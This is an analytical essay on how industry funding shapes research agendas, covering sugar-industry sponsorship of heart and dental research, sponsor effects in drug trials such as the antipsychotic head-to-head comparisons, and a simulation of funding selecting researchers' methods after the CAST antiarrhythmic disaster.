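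Johns and Oppenheimer also note that food companies commonly funded nutrition research in the 1960s, that journals did not require authors to disclose this funding, and that researchers on both sides of the debate accepted it. According to Greger, the egg industry paid for a speaking tour by Yudkin, presumably to draw attention away from cholesterol, and Yudkin's book against sugar thanks food and drug companies for their generous support. The tour is evidence that the egg industry paid for publicity, but not that it paid for research.

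Dairy money has supported research on both sides of the debate over fat and heart disease. The National Dairy Council funded key studies behind the case against fat, a conclusion that went against its interests. Slate Star Codex's *Some Context For That NYT Sugar Article* (2016) cites two more recent papers with results more favorable to dairy. One, an analysis supported by the council, found no link between saturated fat and heart disease. The other found that replacing fat with sugar doesn't help and may do harm. Two of its authors had ties to the council, and a third had ties to a beef association.

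The influence of rival sponsors may partly cancel out, but only on questions where their interests conflict. Egg producers and sugar refiners could each gain from a finding against the other's product, but neither had much reason to pay for a study of whether people should eat less of both. In 1957 Yudkin himself doubted that heart disease had a single dietary cause. The debate nevertheless became a contest between two suspected causes, which the 2018 chapter on his career attributes to professional ambition, the influence of government and the food industry, and a fashion for explaining disease by single nutrients. Such a contest would have suited competing sponsors, though there is no evidence that they created it.

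### The reply

In a 2018 letter, *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Stanton Glantz replied that the historians had criticised news stories and a podcast instead of their peer-reviewed papers. They wrote that they had found the review biased but had not concluded that it meaningfully shaped dietary science or policy. They added that Hegsted's willingness to upset the dairy and meat industries had no bearing on whether he treated the evidence on sugar fairly.

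The denial is accurate about the review by itself. But the abstract of their 2016 paper suggests that the industry's wider research programme "successfully cast doubt about the hazards of sucrose", which is a claim about effects. Glantz went further in Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, claiming that the published review had delayed a scientific consensus on sugar and heart disease "for decades". In their response to Kearns and colleagues, Johns and Oppenheimer quoted several such remarks and rightly held the authors responsible for them, since far more people read the interviews than the paper.

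The two sides disagree less about bias than they seem to. Johns and Oppenheimer explain that reviews of that period usually mixed published findings with the reviewers' own opinions, so Hegsted's convictions very likely influenced this one. That explains how an honest scientist could have treated the evidence on sugar too harshly, but it doesn't show that he treated it fairly.

The historians have the better argument about what the money did. Nobody has produced evidence that the review would have reached different conclusions without it, and the scientists' earlier work suggests that it wouldn't have. Project 226 therefore seems to have worked mainly through the choice of researchers. The foundation found scientists who already thought sugar fairly harmless to the heart and paid them to explain why in a long review in a leading journal. It also had opportunities to influence the content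 through the objective, the articles and the drafts, but we don't know how far it succeeded.

The secrecy is harder to excuse, because readers in 1967 would surely have wanted to know that a sugar trade body had set the review's aim, even though the journal did not require disclosure until 1984. The Sugar Association, the American trade group, has since conceded in a statement carried by Medical News Today that the foundation should have been more open, but said that disclosure was not the norm at the time.

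Neither side's documents show how much the review influenced later policy. Walter Willett, a Harvard epidemiologist, told The Verge that the low-fat campaign of the 1980s and 1990s came mostly from well-intentioned people who ignored the data, and that the sugar industry was not its main cause. To show otherwise, a historian would have to show that the review influenced the committees that wrote the guidelines, and explain why those committees wouldn't have relied on the many other studies that blamed fat.

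### Project 259

John Hickson, the foundation's vice president of research, faced a real scientific puzzle. When researchers gave rats an antibiotic, cholesterol rose in the animals that ate starch but not in those that ate sucrose, which suggested that gut bacteria played a part in the two foods' different effects. Hickson wrote to Hegsted in 1965 that a related question about gut bacteria had disturbed him for some time. In 1968 the foundation began paying for an experiment on that question.

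*Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) describes an experiment by W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham, in England. Pover raised rats in sealed isolators so that their guts contained no bacteria. He planned to feed them a high-sugar diet and measure their triglycerides, then do the same with starch. He would then expose the same rats to bacteria and put them back on sugar. If their triglycerides rose only once they had bacteria, the bacteria must play a part in turning sugar into blood fat.

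The foundation gave him $29,304 between June 1968 and September 1970. The equipment arrived late, so he had done only preliminary work when the foundation's representatives visited in June 1969. But he had already found that the urine of rats on an ordinary laboratory diet contained more of a substance that blocks the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than the urine of rats on sucrose. In its own report, the foundation called this one of the first demonstrations of a biological difference between rats fed sucrose and rats fed starch.

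In August 1970 Pover reported that triglycerides had fallen sharply in his germ-free rats on sugar. He still needed about 18 weeks to feed them starch and expose them to bacteria, but his funding would run out roughly 12 weeks before he could finish. On 10 September Hickson reported to industry executives on which projects had produced useful information, and rated the value of Project 259 as "nil". The foundation did not extend the grant, and Kearns and colleagues found no published results.

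The Sugar Association gives three reasons for the decision that are unrelated to the findings: the study was late, it was over budget, and the foundation was reorganising. Kearns and colleagues confirm the delay. The reorganisation is a weaker reason, because the foundation had become the International Sugar Research Foundation in July 1968, two years before the decision, although Hickson's assessment was still part of the transition. Another 12 weeks would have cost about $3,000 at the project's average rate of spending.

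The association also told PBS, in *Sugar industry withheld possible evidence of cancer link 50 years ago*, that the British Nutrition Foundation was meant to finish the work, and that the association doesn't know why this never happened. Such a plan would make it less likely that anyone wanted to suppress the study. But the foundation's 1969–70 report records only that Pover hoped to find money elsewhere.

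The claim that the industry withheld the results also needs some qualification. A March 1974 foundation report summarises them in one sentence: triglycerides rose on sucrose in rats with normal bacteria and fell in germ-free rats. The references in Kearns and colleagues' paper suggest that this report is the foundation's printed survey *Sugar Research 1943–1972*. If so, the main result did appear in print, though heart specialists were unlikely to look for it there. The reported result is also close to the one Pover was still hoping for in August 1970, so he may have got further than the surviving letters show.

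The result would have mattered to the debate over triglycerides. The link to cancer is much more speculative. Scientists in the 1960s knew that people with bladder cancer tended to have high levels of beta-glucuronidase in their urine, and Kearns and colleagues infer that publishing the result would have raised suspicion that sugar was a carcinogen. They note that in October 1969 US regulators removed cyclamates, a rival group of sweeteners, from the list of foods generally recognised as safe after rats on high doses developed bladder tumours. But Pover had reported only a difference in the urine, not tumours. His comparison diet also contained soybean, fish meal and yeast, so something other than starch may have caused the difference.

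Project 259 is best described as a line of research that the foundation abandoned. The foundation did not alter Pover's data, and there is no record that it forbade him to publish. When Hickson wrote "nil", he was judging the project's value to the sugar industry, and evidence against sugar was worth nothing to the industry. His verdict is sometimes read as a cover-up. But a sponsor that judges projects this way will tend to drop the ones that threaten it, even if nobody sets out to hide anything.

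### The programme against tooth decay

The foundation's two heart projects together cost less than $36,000. Its work on tooth decay involved the government's National Caries Program ("caries" means tooth decay), which had a budget of $6 million.

The National Institute of Dental Research, a federal agency, began planning the programme in 1966 and hoped to eradicate tooth decay within a decade. Its scientists had identified a bacterium, *Streptococcus mutans*, as a major cause of decay. Sucrose seemed worse than other sugars because the bacterium turns it into dextrans, sticky molecules that help the bacterium cling to teeth. In 1967 the agency's advisory council named three approaches: making the bacteria less harmful, delivering fluoride, and changing what people eat.

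The last of these worried the sugar industry. Robert Stephan, a scientist at the agency, was working on an animal test that could rank everyday foods by how much tooth decay they caused, and sugary foods were likely to rank near the top.

The industry could not deny that sugar rots teeth. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the foundation stated in its 1950 annual report that its dental research aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". From 1967 it contributed $12,000 to a laboratory funded mainly by chocolate and confectionery makers. The laboratory used monkeys to develop a vaccine against decay and an enzyme to break up dextrans. A Montreal newspaper reported that the enzyme might one day be mixed with sugar and sprinkled on cakes.

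The enzyme and the vaccine were reasonable things to try, and the government's scientists had tried both. But when the foundation invited a British dental professor, Neil Jenkins, to assess such methods in June 1969, he was sceptical. He doubted that the enzyme was stable enough to be very useful, and he saw fluoridation as the only well-established method that required no effort from patients. The foundation still promoted both the enzyme and the vaccine in its later advice to the government.

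By then the foundation's president was Philip Ross, who had once run the dental agency's research grants section, and the foundation had moved its headquarters close to the National Institutes of Health. In October 1969, the month the government's steering committee met to choose the programme's priorities, Ross convened a panel on the same subject. The panel included all nine members of the committee except Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had singled out sucrose as the worst sugar for teeth.

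Late that year the foundation sent the agency a report on research priorities. Kearns and her colleagues compared the report line by line with the agency's first call for proposals, published in 1971. They found that 78% of the report had gone into the call. Of the call's 274 lines on research priorities, 110 came from the industry, about a third of those word for word.

*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, a 2025 history, describes the industry as essentially ghost-writing much of the programme's agenda, with water fluoridation as its highest priority. That overstates the industry's role, because 60% of the lines came from elsewhere. The call's opening praised fluoridation in the industry's words, but the comparison by Kearns and her colleagues does not list fluoridation among the call's research priorities.

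Even the 78% figure shows only where the wording came from. The foundation consulted almost the whole government committee before writing its report, so some of the text may have restated the committee's own opinions. In September 1969, before the panel met, the agency's scientific director told a sugar industry symposium that eliminating sucrose was "not practical as a public health measure". Kearns and her colleagues say they don't know why the agency took this position. They suggest that officials may have wanted the goodwill of the food companies, which would have to put any protective additives into their products.

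The best evidence of industry influence is the omission of research on how much decay different foods cause. The foundation's own panel recommended such a study, but the foundation left it out of its list of major approaches and its report to the government. In March 1970 the government's task force discussed a dozen ways to test foods. Its members disagreed about which was best, but nobody argued against developing a standard test. The 1971 call still did not include developing one.

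This is the clearest of the three cases of agenda-shaping. The researchers who won the contracts were free to do sound work on enzymes, additives and sealants, and some of it was useful. The programme's most successful products were sealants and fluoride applied to the teeth, while the enzyme failed in human trials and phosphates added to food did nothing useful. Tooth decay among American children fell by more than 30% during the 1970s, but 64% of them still had some in 1980.

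Meanwhile, few people studied which foods damaged teeth. Basil Bibby, a member of the steering committee, recalled in 1990 that the agency had approved only "one or two small research grants" on the subject, but hundreds of generous ones for work it considered more scientific. Because the agency was the main funder of American dental research, no group in the country had enough money to study the subject properly.

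The gap had practical consequences. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission proposed limits on advertising decay-causing foods to children, and in 1980 federal health officials proposed banning such foods from schools. Both proposals failed. Lobbying was a major reason, but another was that regulators had no standard test for identifying these foods; the agency had started work on one only in 1977.

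However, an earlier test might not have been enough. Scientists agreed on a standard method in 1985, with industry input, but only for showing that a food was safe for teeth. In 1996 regulators began to allow products made with sugar substitutes to carry the claim that they do not promote tooth decay, but still did not require a warning on foods that promote it.

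## How do drug companies get favourable evidence from well-run trials?

A drug company can get favourable evidence from a well-run trial by choosing a question that its drug is likely to do well on. It decides what to compare the drug with, at what dose, in which patients, and what to measure and for how long. Each of these choices can favour the drug without breaking any rule of good trial conduct.

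### How a randomised trial works

A randomised trial lets chance decide which treatment each patient gets. Without this, the patients who take a drug may differ from the start from those who don't, perhaps because sicker patients are keener to try it, so comparing the two groups isn't enough to show whether the drug works.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) describes the ideal drug trial. The researcher takes a representative sample of the people who might use the drug and randomly splits them into two groups. One group gets the drug, and the other gets no treatment (or, in many trials, a placebo or another drug). The researcher handles both groups identically in every other way, follows them for a fixed period, and compares them on outcomes chosen in advance. If the groups end up different, the drug is the likely cause. Whether the result also holds for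 other patients depends on how representative the sample was.

Randomisation has long been a way to keep interested parties honest. In the seventeenth century Jan Baptiste van Helmont, who opposed bloodletting, challenged its supporters to a contest for 300 florins. They would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by casting lots, so that neither side could pick the healthier ones. Each side would then treat its own half, and they would count the funerals. There is no sign that the contest took place. Modern researchers have sometimes cheated the randomisation, for example by holding sealed envelopes up to the light to see which treatment the next patient would get. According to a study that Di Tillio and colleagues cite, trials that conceal the allocation badly report effects about 40% larger than properly randomised ones.

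Concealment, blinding and random allocation protect a trial's chosen comparison from bias, but they don't ensure that it was the right one.

### The antipsychotic trials

By the early 2000s several companies were selling second-generation antipsychotics, a newer class of drugs for schizophrenia, and doctors needed to know which was best. Head-to-head trials, which compare two active drugs directly, should have shown this. Heres, Davis and colleagues gathered 42 reports of such trials in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), most funded by the maker of one of the drugs being compared.

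Researchers took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", and blanked out the doses. Two physicians who didn't know which company had paid for each trial then scored which drug the abstract favoured on a six-point scale. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30, and the physicians agreed on the winner every time. Among the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts, it came out ahead in 19, so peer review made no visible difference.

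For several pairs of drugs, both manufacturers had sponsored trials comparing the two, and the winner tended to change with the sponsor. For example, two trials of olanzapine against risperidone reached contradictory conclusions. The paper's title describes a circle in which each drug beats the next, which is possible only if "beats" doesn't mean the same thing each time. Its meaning can change when trials use different doses, patients or measures, even if every measurement is correct.

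Heres and one colleague therefore looked through the full reports for features that might have helped the sponsor. The clearest examples concern dose. Studies in the mid-1990s indicated that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders without extra benefit. Trials by its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg. Competitors' trials consistently used higher doses, and some allowed up to 12 mg, which would make risperidone look harder to tolerate than it is at lower doses.

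A dose can also be too low. Trials often capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which ruled out the most effective dose of 20 mg. In some trials clozapine averaged less than 400 mg, although doses of 600 or even 900 mg had worked very well in patients who had not responded to other drugs. Some of these choices have innocent explanations. Many trials followed the dose range on the manufacturer's package insert, and the earliest ones probably came before the better evidence on risperidone. As a simple remedy, Heres and colleagues suggest asking the rival company what dose of its drug to use.

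The problem also occurs outside psychiatry. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* cites an earlier study of trials with unequal doses. The sponsor's drug usually got the higher dose, which would tend to make it look more effective, though perhaps also less safe.

### Patients, length and outcomes

Doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone or clozapine gradually, but patients can start olanzapine at full dose. In a trial of a few weeks, patients on olanzapine therefore spend more of the time on an effective dose. A longer trial would shrink this advantage. Raising a dose quickly can also cause side effects, so a short trial doesn't favour olanzapine in every respect.

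Some longer trials treated everyone for up to eight weeks, then dropped the patients who hadn't responded and followed the rest for up to a year. This design is reasonable for studying relapse but poor for finding out how well a drug works in general, because the later results leave out the people it didn't help.

The choice of patients also matters from the start. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when trials began comparing newer drugs with it, so some volunteers had probably already tried it without success. Enrolling such people puts risperidone at a disadvantage, and the reports seldom stated whether the researchers had excluded them. Heres and colleagues couldn't measure how much difference this made. A better-measured example comes from 111 randomised trials of an American energy-saving programme, which Di Tillio and colleagues describe. The company behind the programme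 tended to start in places where the programme had a large effect, and the savings were smaller at later sites. The early sites were unrepresentative even though the trials covered more than 8 million people.

Companies can also choose what to measure. Suppose a company's drug is known for causing little weight gain. The company can compare it with a drug known for causing a lot, make weight the main outcome, and be fairly sure of a favourable result. The result would be true, and some patients would care about it, but it would add little to what doctors already knew and wouldn't show which drug controls hallucinations better. Heres and colleagues question such trials on the basis of the uncertainty principle, under which patients should enter a randomised trial only if there is substantial doubt about which treatment would benefit them most. Surrogate endpoints carry a further danger, as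 doctors learned from drugs that corrected irregular heart rhythms.

### "No worse than"

Most trials test whether one treatment is better than another. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new drug is not much worse than an established one, and the researchers decide beforehand how much worse is acceptable. In two of the antipsychotic trials, the limit was a loss of just over 60% of the older drug's effect.

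The 60% limit is generous. If the older drug lowers a symptom score by 20 points, the new drug passes when the trial can rule out an effect smaller than 12 points. A trial might estimate the new drug's effect at 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.5 to 17.5. The company may then call its drug non-inferior because the whole interval lies above 12, even though the same data show that the drug is worse, since the whole interval is also below 20. (A real analysis would also allow for uncertainty about the older drug's effect.) Heres and colleagues call a limit this low "hardly acceptable".

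Non-inferiority trials are a legitimate design. A drug that works slightly less well may be worth having if it is safer or cheaper, and a trial against placebo may be unethical when a good treatment exists. But the finding depends on the margin, which is how much worse the new drug can be and still count as "non-inferior". A reader who sees only that word in an abstract won't know what the margin was.

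### Choosing the opponent

A company can avoid these complications by not testing its drug against a rival. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* examined 577 trials involving the 15 companies that had sponsored the most registered trials. In 187 of them the comparator was a placebo, and in another 105 it was the same treatment at a different dose or given in a different way. So about half of the trials could not show how the treatment compared with any other. The other 285 trials did use a different active treatment as the comparator, but in 47% of these a single company owned all the treatments being compared.

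A placebo trial is often the right first step, since a drug that can't beat a placebo isn't worth comparing with other treatments. But when companies stop there, they leave untested whether the drug works better than those treatments.

### How far the antipsychotic findings go

Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative, because only repeating each trial without the suspect feature could show whether it had changed the outcome. They also say that most of the features were subtle and did not reflect an attempt to mislead. Another weakness is that the people who searched the reports knew who had sponsored each trial and were looking for things that could have helped that sponsor, so they were likely to find some.

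Some of the problems they found were in the reporting rather than the choice of question. Some reports gave good news in detail but put bad news in a brief sentence at the end, or left it out. Some research groups presented the same trial at several conferences under different first authors, which made one study look like several. An alert referee could catch many of these faults.

Later evidence supports the concern about dose in at least one case. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found that clozapine was better than risperidone when given at more than 400 mg a day. The average dose in several of the earlier trials did not reach that level. A company that kept clozapine below it could have honestly reported that its own drug did just as well.

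The same analysis found that, on overall symptoms at least, olanzapine did better than risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone did better than quetiapine. Two of the three victories in Heres's title were therefore real, and the contradictions in the literature did not mean that the drugs were equally effective.

### Head-to-head trials in the rest of medicine

Schizophrenia might be unusual, since doctors measure it with rating scales and several companies were competing for one market. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, looked at all of medicine. They took a random half of the trial reports that a search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, returned for 2011, and kept the 319 head-to-head trials with at least 100 participants. Companies had funded 182 of these trials, which enrolled 82% of all the participants.

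The researchers counted a result as favourable if the experimental treatment met its goal on at least one main outcome. 83.3% of the company-funded trials were favourable, compared with 58.6% of those with only non-profit funding and 70% of those that named no funder. Companies also ran 57 trials that aimed to show only that a treatment was equivalent to or no worse than another, and 55 succeeded.

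This easier test helped whoever used it, but companies did better with or without it. The odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with company funding, and they were still 2.8 times as high after Flacco and colleagues adjusted for the design and size of the trials. Leaving out the 57 that used the easier test, a little over three-quarters of the companies' trials were favourable, whereas they report that new treatments typically prove superior to standard ones in only about half of trials.

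More than three-quarters of the 319 trials compared products of different companies, but in only three did two companies whose drugs were being compared both fund the trial. Two such sponsors would have opposite interests in every choice of dose, patient and outcome. Van Helmont's contest had opposing sponsors, an arrangement that modern companies almost always avoid.

The pattern continues in recent trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most-cited trials of those years. Of the 409 with any industry funding, 364 (89%) reached conclusions that favoured the sponsored treatment. The share was 92% where companies paid for everything and 80% where they split the cost with others. These are the trials doctors hear most about, but the figures probably overstate the success rate of company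 trials in general, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial that found something useful.

### What the standard checks measure

The broadest evidence on the funding effect is still the Cochrane review that Andreas Lundh and colleagues published in 2017. They found that sponsored studies report favourable efficacy results and favourable conclusions more often than other studies, and rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. They could conclude almost nothing about harms because only four papers had usable data. The confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with sponsored studies reporting reassuring results on harm much less often than others or nearly three times as often.

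Sponsored studies did no worse than others on the usual measures of bias. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias these measures can't explain.

The Cochrane handbook has reviewers fill in a table for each trial, rating the risk of bias from each feature as low, high or unclear. They check how the researchers generated the random sequence, whether they concealed it, and whether patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment. They also check for patients who dropped out and results that went unreported. All of these checks concern whether the trial gives a trustworthy answer to the question it was designed to address.

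Researchers comparing olanzapine with 12 mg of risperidone could randomise properly, blind everybody, lose no patients and report every outcome. Their trial would earn a low risk of bias on every one of those entries. The rating would be correct, because the trial would accurately compare olanzapine with too high a dose of risperidone. An expert reviewer might record the unfair dose under the handbook's category for other biases, but would need to know the right dose of the rival drug, which the other entries don't require. The table also covers only one trial, so it can't record that nobody has run a different one.

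### Do companies simply back winners?

Companies run several rounds of small, early trials before they pay for a large one, and they drop drugs that do badly, so the remaining drugs can be expected to win more than half of their large trials. Flacco and colleagues list this as one of four possible explanations for their results. The others are that company trials are more rigorous, that companies choose weak comparators or convenient outcomes, and that they leave unfavourable trials unpublished. They say that nobody can currently determine how much each contributes.

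Companies tend to fund trials of drugs they expect to do well, which probably explains much of their overall success rate. But it can't explain why the winner changes with the sponsor when the same two drugs are compared. If olanzapine is better than risperidone, fair trials funded by risperidone's manufacturer should usually show that too.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested exactly the same drugs but had different funders, to isolate the sponsor's effect. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. Since the drugs were the same, their quality can't account for the difference.

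But Oostrom's results also suggest that clever design is not the whole explanation. The trial characteristics she could observe did not explain the gap, while publication bias was important. If two companies each run several fair trials of the same pair of drugs, chance alone will give each company some results that favour its own drug. If each publishes only those results, the literature will contain the same contradictions that Heres and colleagues found, even if nobody picked an unfair dose. This is concealment rather than agenda-shaping, and Oostrom thinks that registering trials in advance may overcome it.

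Suppose the objection is right, and every sponsored drug won because it was better and every company funded only the trials it expected to win. Each published result would be correct, but doctors would still lack the trials that companies expected to lose. Those are often the trials doctors would need to know when to prescribe something else.

### Are sponsored trials better?

Drug company trials are in many ways well run. In Flacco's sample, the median company trial had 419 participants, against 212 for trials with non-profit funding, and companies registered 86% of their trials in a public database, against 74%. Siena and colleagues found full protocols available for 92% of trials that companies had paid for alone, compared with 72% of the rest. Companies were much worse at sharing data, which outsiders could already get from only one of their 303 trials, compared with 15 of the other 297.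 The nine antipsychotic trials without company money had between nine and 113 patients in each group. Heres and colleagues say that independent trials are often too small to find a real difference between drugs.

Trial size could explain the funding effect. A large trial is more likely to detect a real advantage, so a company that ran larger trials would report more successes even if it chose its comparisons fairly. Flacco and colleagues found that larger trials were no more likely to be favourable after adjusting for funding and design. But they excluded trials with fewer than 100 participants, so size may matter more among those.

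Running a trial well also can't make up for a poor choice of comparison. Doubling the number of patients in the trial of olanzapine against 12 mg of risperidone would measure the difference between those treatments more precisely, but a doctor who prescribes 4 mg of risperidone still wouldn't learn from it how olanzapine compares with that dose.

### What patients want to know

Patients may have quite different questions from the ones these trials address. The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, brings together patients, carers and health professionals to agree on the most important unanswered questions about treating a condition, such as type 1 diabetes. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared these priorities with the trials that researchers were running, and concluded that there was an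 important mismatch.

Crowe and colleagues counted 126 treatments in the partnerships' priorities and compared the types of treatment with those in registered trials from 2003 to 2012, treating commercial and non-commercial trials separately. They later corrected an error in their table. The method is fairly coarse because two trials of the same type of treatment can answer very different questions, so even a close match would not have proved that patients were getting the research they wanted.

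*Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patients' priorities*, a study of people on dialysis or close to needing it, used a finer measure by looking for research on the ten questions that these patients and their caregivers had ranked highest. Only about 20% of the research it examined addressed any of them. The right figure is hard to determine, since nobody would want all kidney research to be about ten questions, but it is harder to defend giving four of the ten virtually no attention.

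Drug companies are not solely to blame for this. The figure was about 20% in leading medical journals, in trial registries and in the portfolios of major national funding organisations. If public funders neglect the same questions, company money is at most part of the reason. The study points to the lack of patient involvement when funders set priorities.

*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* tries to trace the companies' part in 95,415 articles published in the 30 most influential biomedical journals between 1999 and 2018. About 40% of the most common phrases in the articles' titles, keywords and abstracts belonged to molecular biology, 15% to cancer and 1% to the pathogens and carriers of recent epidemics. Drug treatment got more attention than the social and environmental causes of disease. Roche, Merck, Novartis and other large companies were among the 200 institutions that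 appeared most often in the network of co-authors.

The paper concludes that drug companies help to set this agenda. That may well be true, but maps of shared authorship show only who works with whom. A university laboratory already studying cancer genes would be an obvious partner for Roche, and the map would look the same whether Roche or the laboratory had chosen the subject.

### Questions without a sponsor

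The incentive is easier to see in a single case. Imagine a drug that patients take for twelve months because the manufacturer tested it for twelve months. Doctors suspect that six would do as well, with fewer side effects. The trial would be simple: let chance decide which patients stop halfway, and check that they do no worse. (The non-inferiority design is exactly right for this.)

If the trial shows that six months of treatment is enough, patients avoid half a year of side effects and insurers save half the cost, but the manufacturer loses half its revenue from each patient. If it shows that six months is not enough, the manufacturer only keeps the sales it already had, so it has little reason to fund the trial. A rival company has no reason to pay either, since the result might make a competing treatment cheaper. The people who would benefit would therefore have to pay for the trial through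 public funders or insurers, and some publicly funded comparison trials do exist.

Lower doses raise the same difficulty, although companies do compare doses of their own drugs, as in the 105 trials of different doses or methods of delivery. A company developing a drug needs a dose that works and that regulators will approve. It has much less reason to look for the smallest dose that works after the launch.

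Heres and colleagues credit the makers of newer antipsychotics with establishing clear dose ranges for those drugs, which helped patients. But the best dose of haloperidol, the standard older antipsychotic, was still in doubt in 2006. Heres and colleagues don't say why, but haloperidol had long been off patent, and a company that paid to settle the question would have shared the benefit with every other manufacturer.

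They also doubted that public money would ever cover all the open questions about schizophrenia, so they wanted to improve company trials rather than give up on them. This is sensible advice for comparing drugs that are still under patent, but it does little for haloperidol, because there may be no company trial to improve.

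## Can funding bias a field in which every researcher is honest?

Funding can bias a field of honest researchers if it goes mainly to those whose methods already suit the sponsor. Those researchers can then run more studies and train more students, so their methods spread without the money changing anyone's mind. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) showed how this works with a computer simulation based on a real disaster, in which doctors prescribed drugs to prevent heart deaths and the drugs caused more of them.

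### The theory about irregular heartbeats

People who survive a heart attack often have irregular heartbeats afterwards, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1970s, many cardiologists thought it obvious that drugs which suppressed the irregular beats would save lives. But Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the theory, warned that the drugs sometimes made the rhythm worse, and he thought the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the treatment by whether they survived.

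Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic, and they used a surrogate endpoint: how well a drug suppressed irregular beats. Measuring this took days or weeks, whereas a survival trial would take years and cost far more. It was reasonable to try, because if the irregular beats caused the deaths, a quick test would get good drugs to patients years sooner. Other researchers took a middle position and tested whether a drug could block a heart attack that they induced electrically. Drugs tended to look less effective in these tests than when researchers counted irregular beats.

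Drug companies looking for academic partners went to researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When manufacturers convened a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Three talks covered how to measure whether the drugs worked. One speaker said it was "unreasonably expensive" to measure whether they prevented cardiac death, another argued against using Lown's system for grading patients by risk, and Morganroth explained how to analyse data on heart rhythm. Researchers with other views attended, but none gave a talk on the subject.

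When Winkle later noticed that the drugs could have deadly side effects and began to test them much more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and joined FDA advisory panels. Holman and Bruner compared the methods Morganroth advocated in 1978 and 1986 and found that working with industry had not changed them. By then, suppression of irregular beats had become the usual measure even among researchers without company money.

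### What happened when somebody counted deaths

The US government eventually supported a large survival trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Researchers first gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs and kept only the 1,727 whose irregular beats the drug suppressed, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). They then randomly assigned those patients to the drug or a placebo. So the drugs had already succeeded by the surrogate endpoint in everyone who entered the comparison.

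In 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). The abstract of the final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), breaks these deaths down by cause. Irregular rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and five on placebo, and all other causes killed three on the drugs and five on placebo.

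Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that such drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that the companies' databases covered more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs but gave no indication of the danger, which CAST found with about 725. The most likely reason is that people with damaged hearts often die anyway, so even if the companies recorded every heartbeat correctly, extra deaths would be hard to notice without a similar group on placebo.

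### The simulation

The real case can't show that choosing which researchers to fund was enough to mislead cardiology, because company money may have swayed some of them without their knowing it. Holman and Bruner therefore adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman to simulate researchers whose beliefs the money could not affect.

In the simulation, twenty researchers choose between two treatments. Treatment A works 50% of the time and treatment B 45% of the time, but the researchers don't know these rates. In the heart drug example, A represents leaving the patient alone and B represents prescribing the drug. In each round, each researcher tests whichever treatment they currently think is better. They then use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch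 with.

Each researcher starts by running between 50 and 100 experiments a round. Their methods also differ, so each has their own success rates for A and B. The simulation draws these rates at random from normal distributions centred on the true rates, and the variance of the distributions determines how diverse the field's methods are. One researcher's method might favour the drug, perhaps because she counts a steadier heartbeat as a success, so that she records success with B 52% of the time and reports it accurately.

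In each round, there is a 2% chance that a newcomer replaces one of the researchers. The newcomer has random beliefs and productivity but copies the methods of an existing researcher. Newcomers are more likely to copy researchers who run more experiments, because Holman and Bruner assume that productive scientists train more students.

The sponsor wants B to win, so it funds anyone whose personal success rate for B exceeds the true rate by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.03, it funds anyone above 0.48. The money pays for extra experiments in each round (20 or 100 in the main simulations) and has no other effect.

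Suppose five of the 20 researchers use methods that favor B, and everyone runs 75 experiments a round. A newcomer has about a one in four chance of copying one of the five, so on average their share of the field stays the same. If the sponsor now pays each of the five to run 100 more experiments, they run 875 of the field's 2,000, and the chance rises to about 44%. Once ten of the 20 use these methods and receive the same funding, it is 70%.

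### More money, more methods

Even without a sponsor, the simulated field did worse as its methods became more diverse, because more researchers happened to use methods that made B look better than A. Adding a small amount of sponsorship money noticeably lowered the chance that the field would settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts lowered it further. The general pattern was the same whether researchers were in touch with many colleagues or only a few.

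When everyone used the same method, every researcher's rate for B was 0.45, so nobody qualified for funding and the sponsor had no influence. This is awkward for philosophers of science who recommend diversity as a protection against bias, because diversity gives a sponsor more to choose from, though it may well also help a field notice its mistakes.

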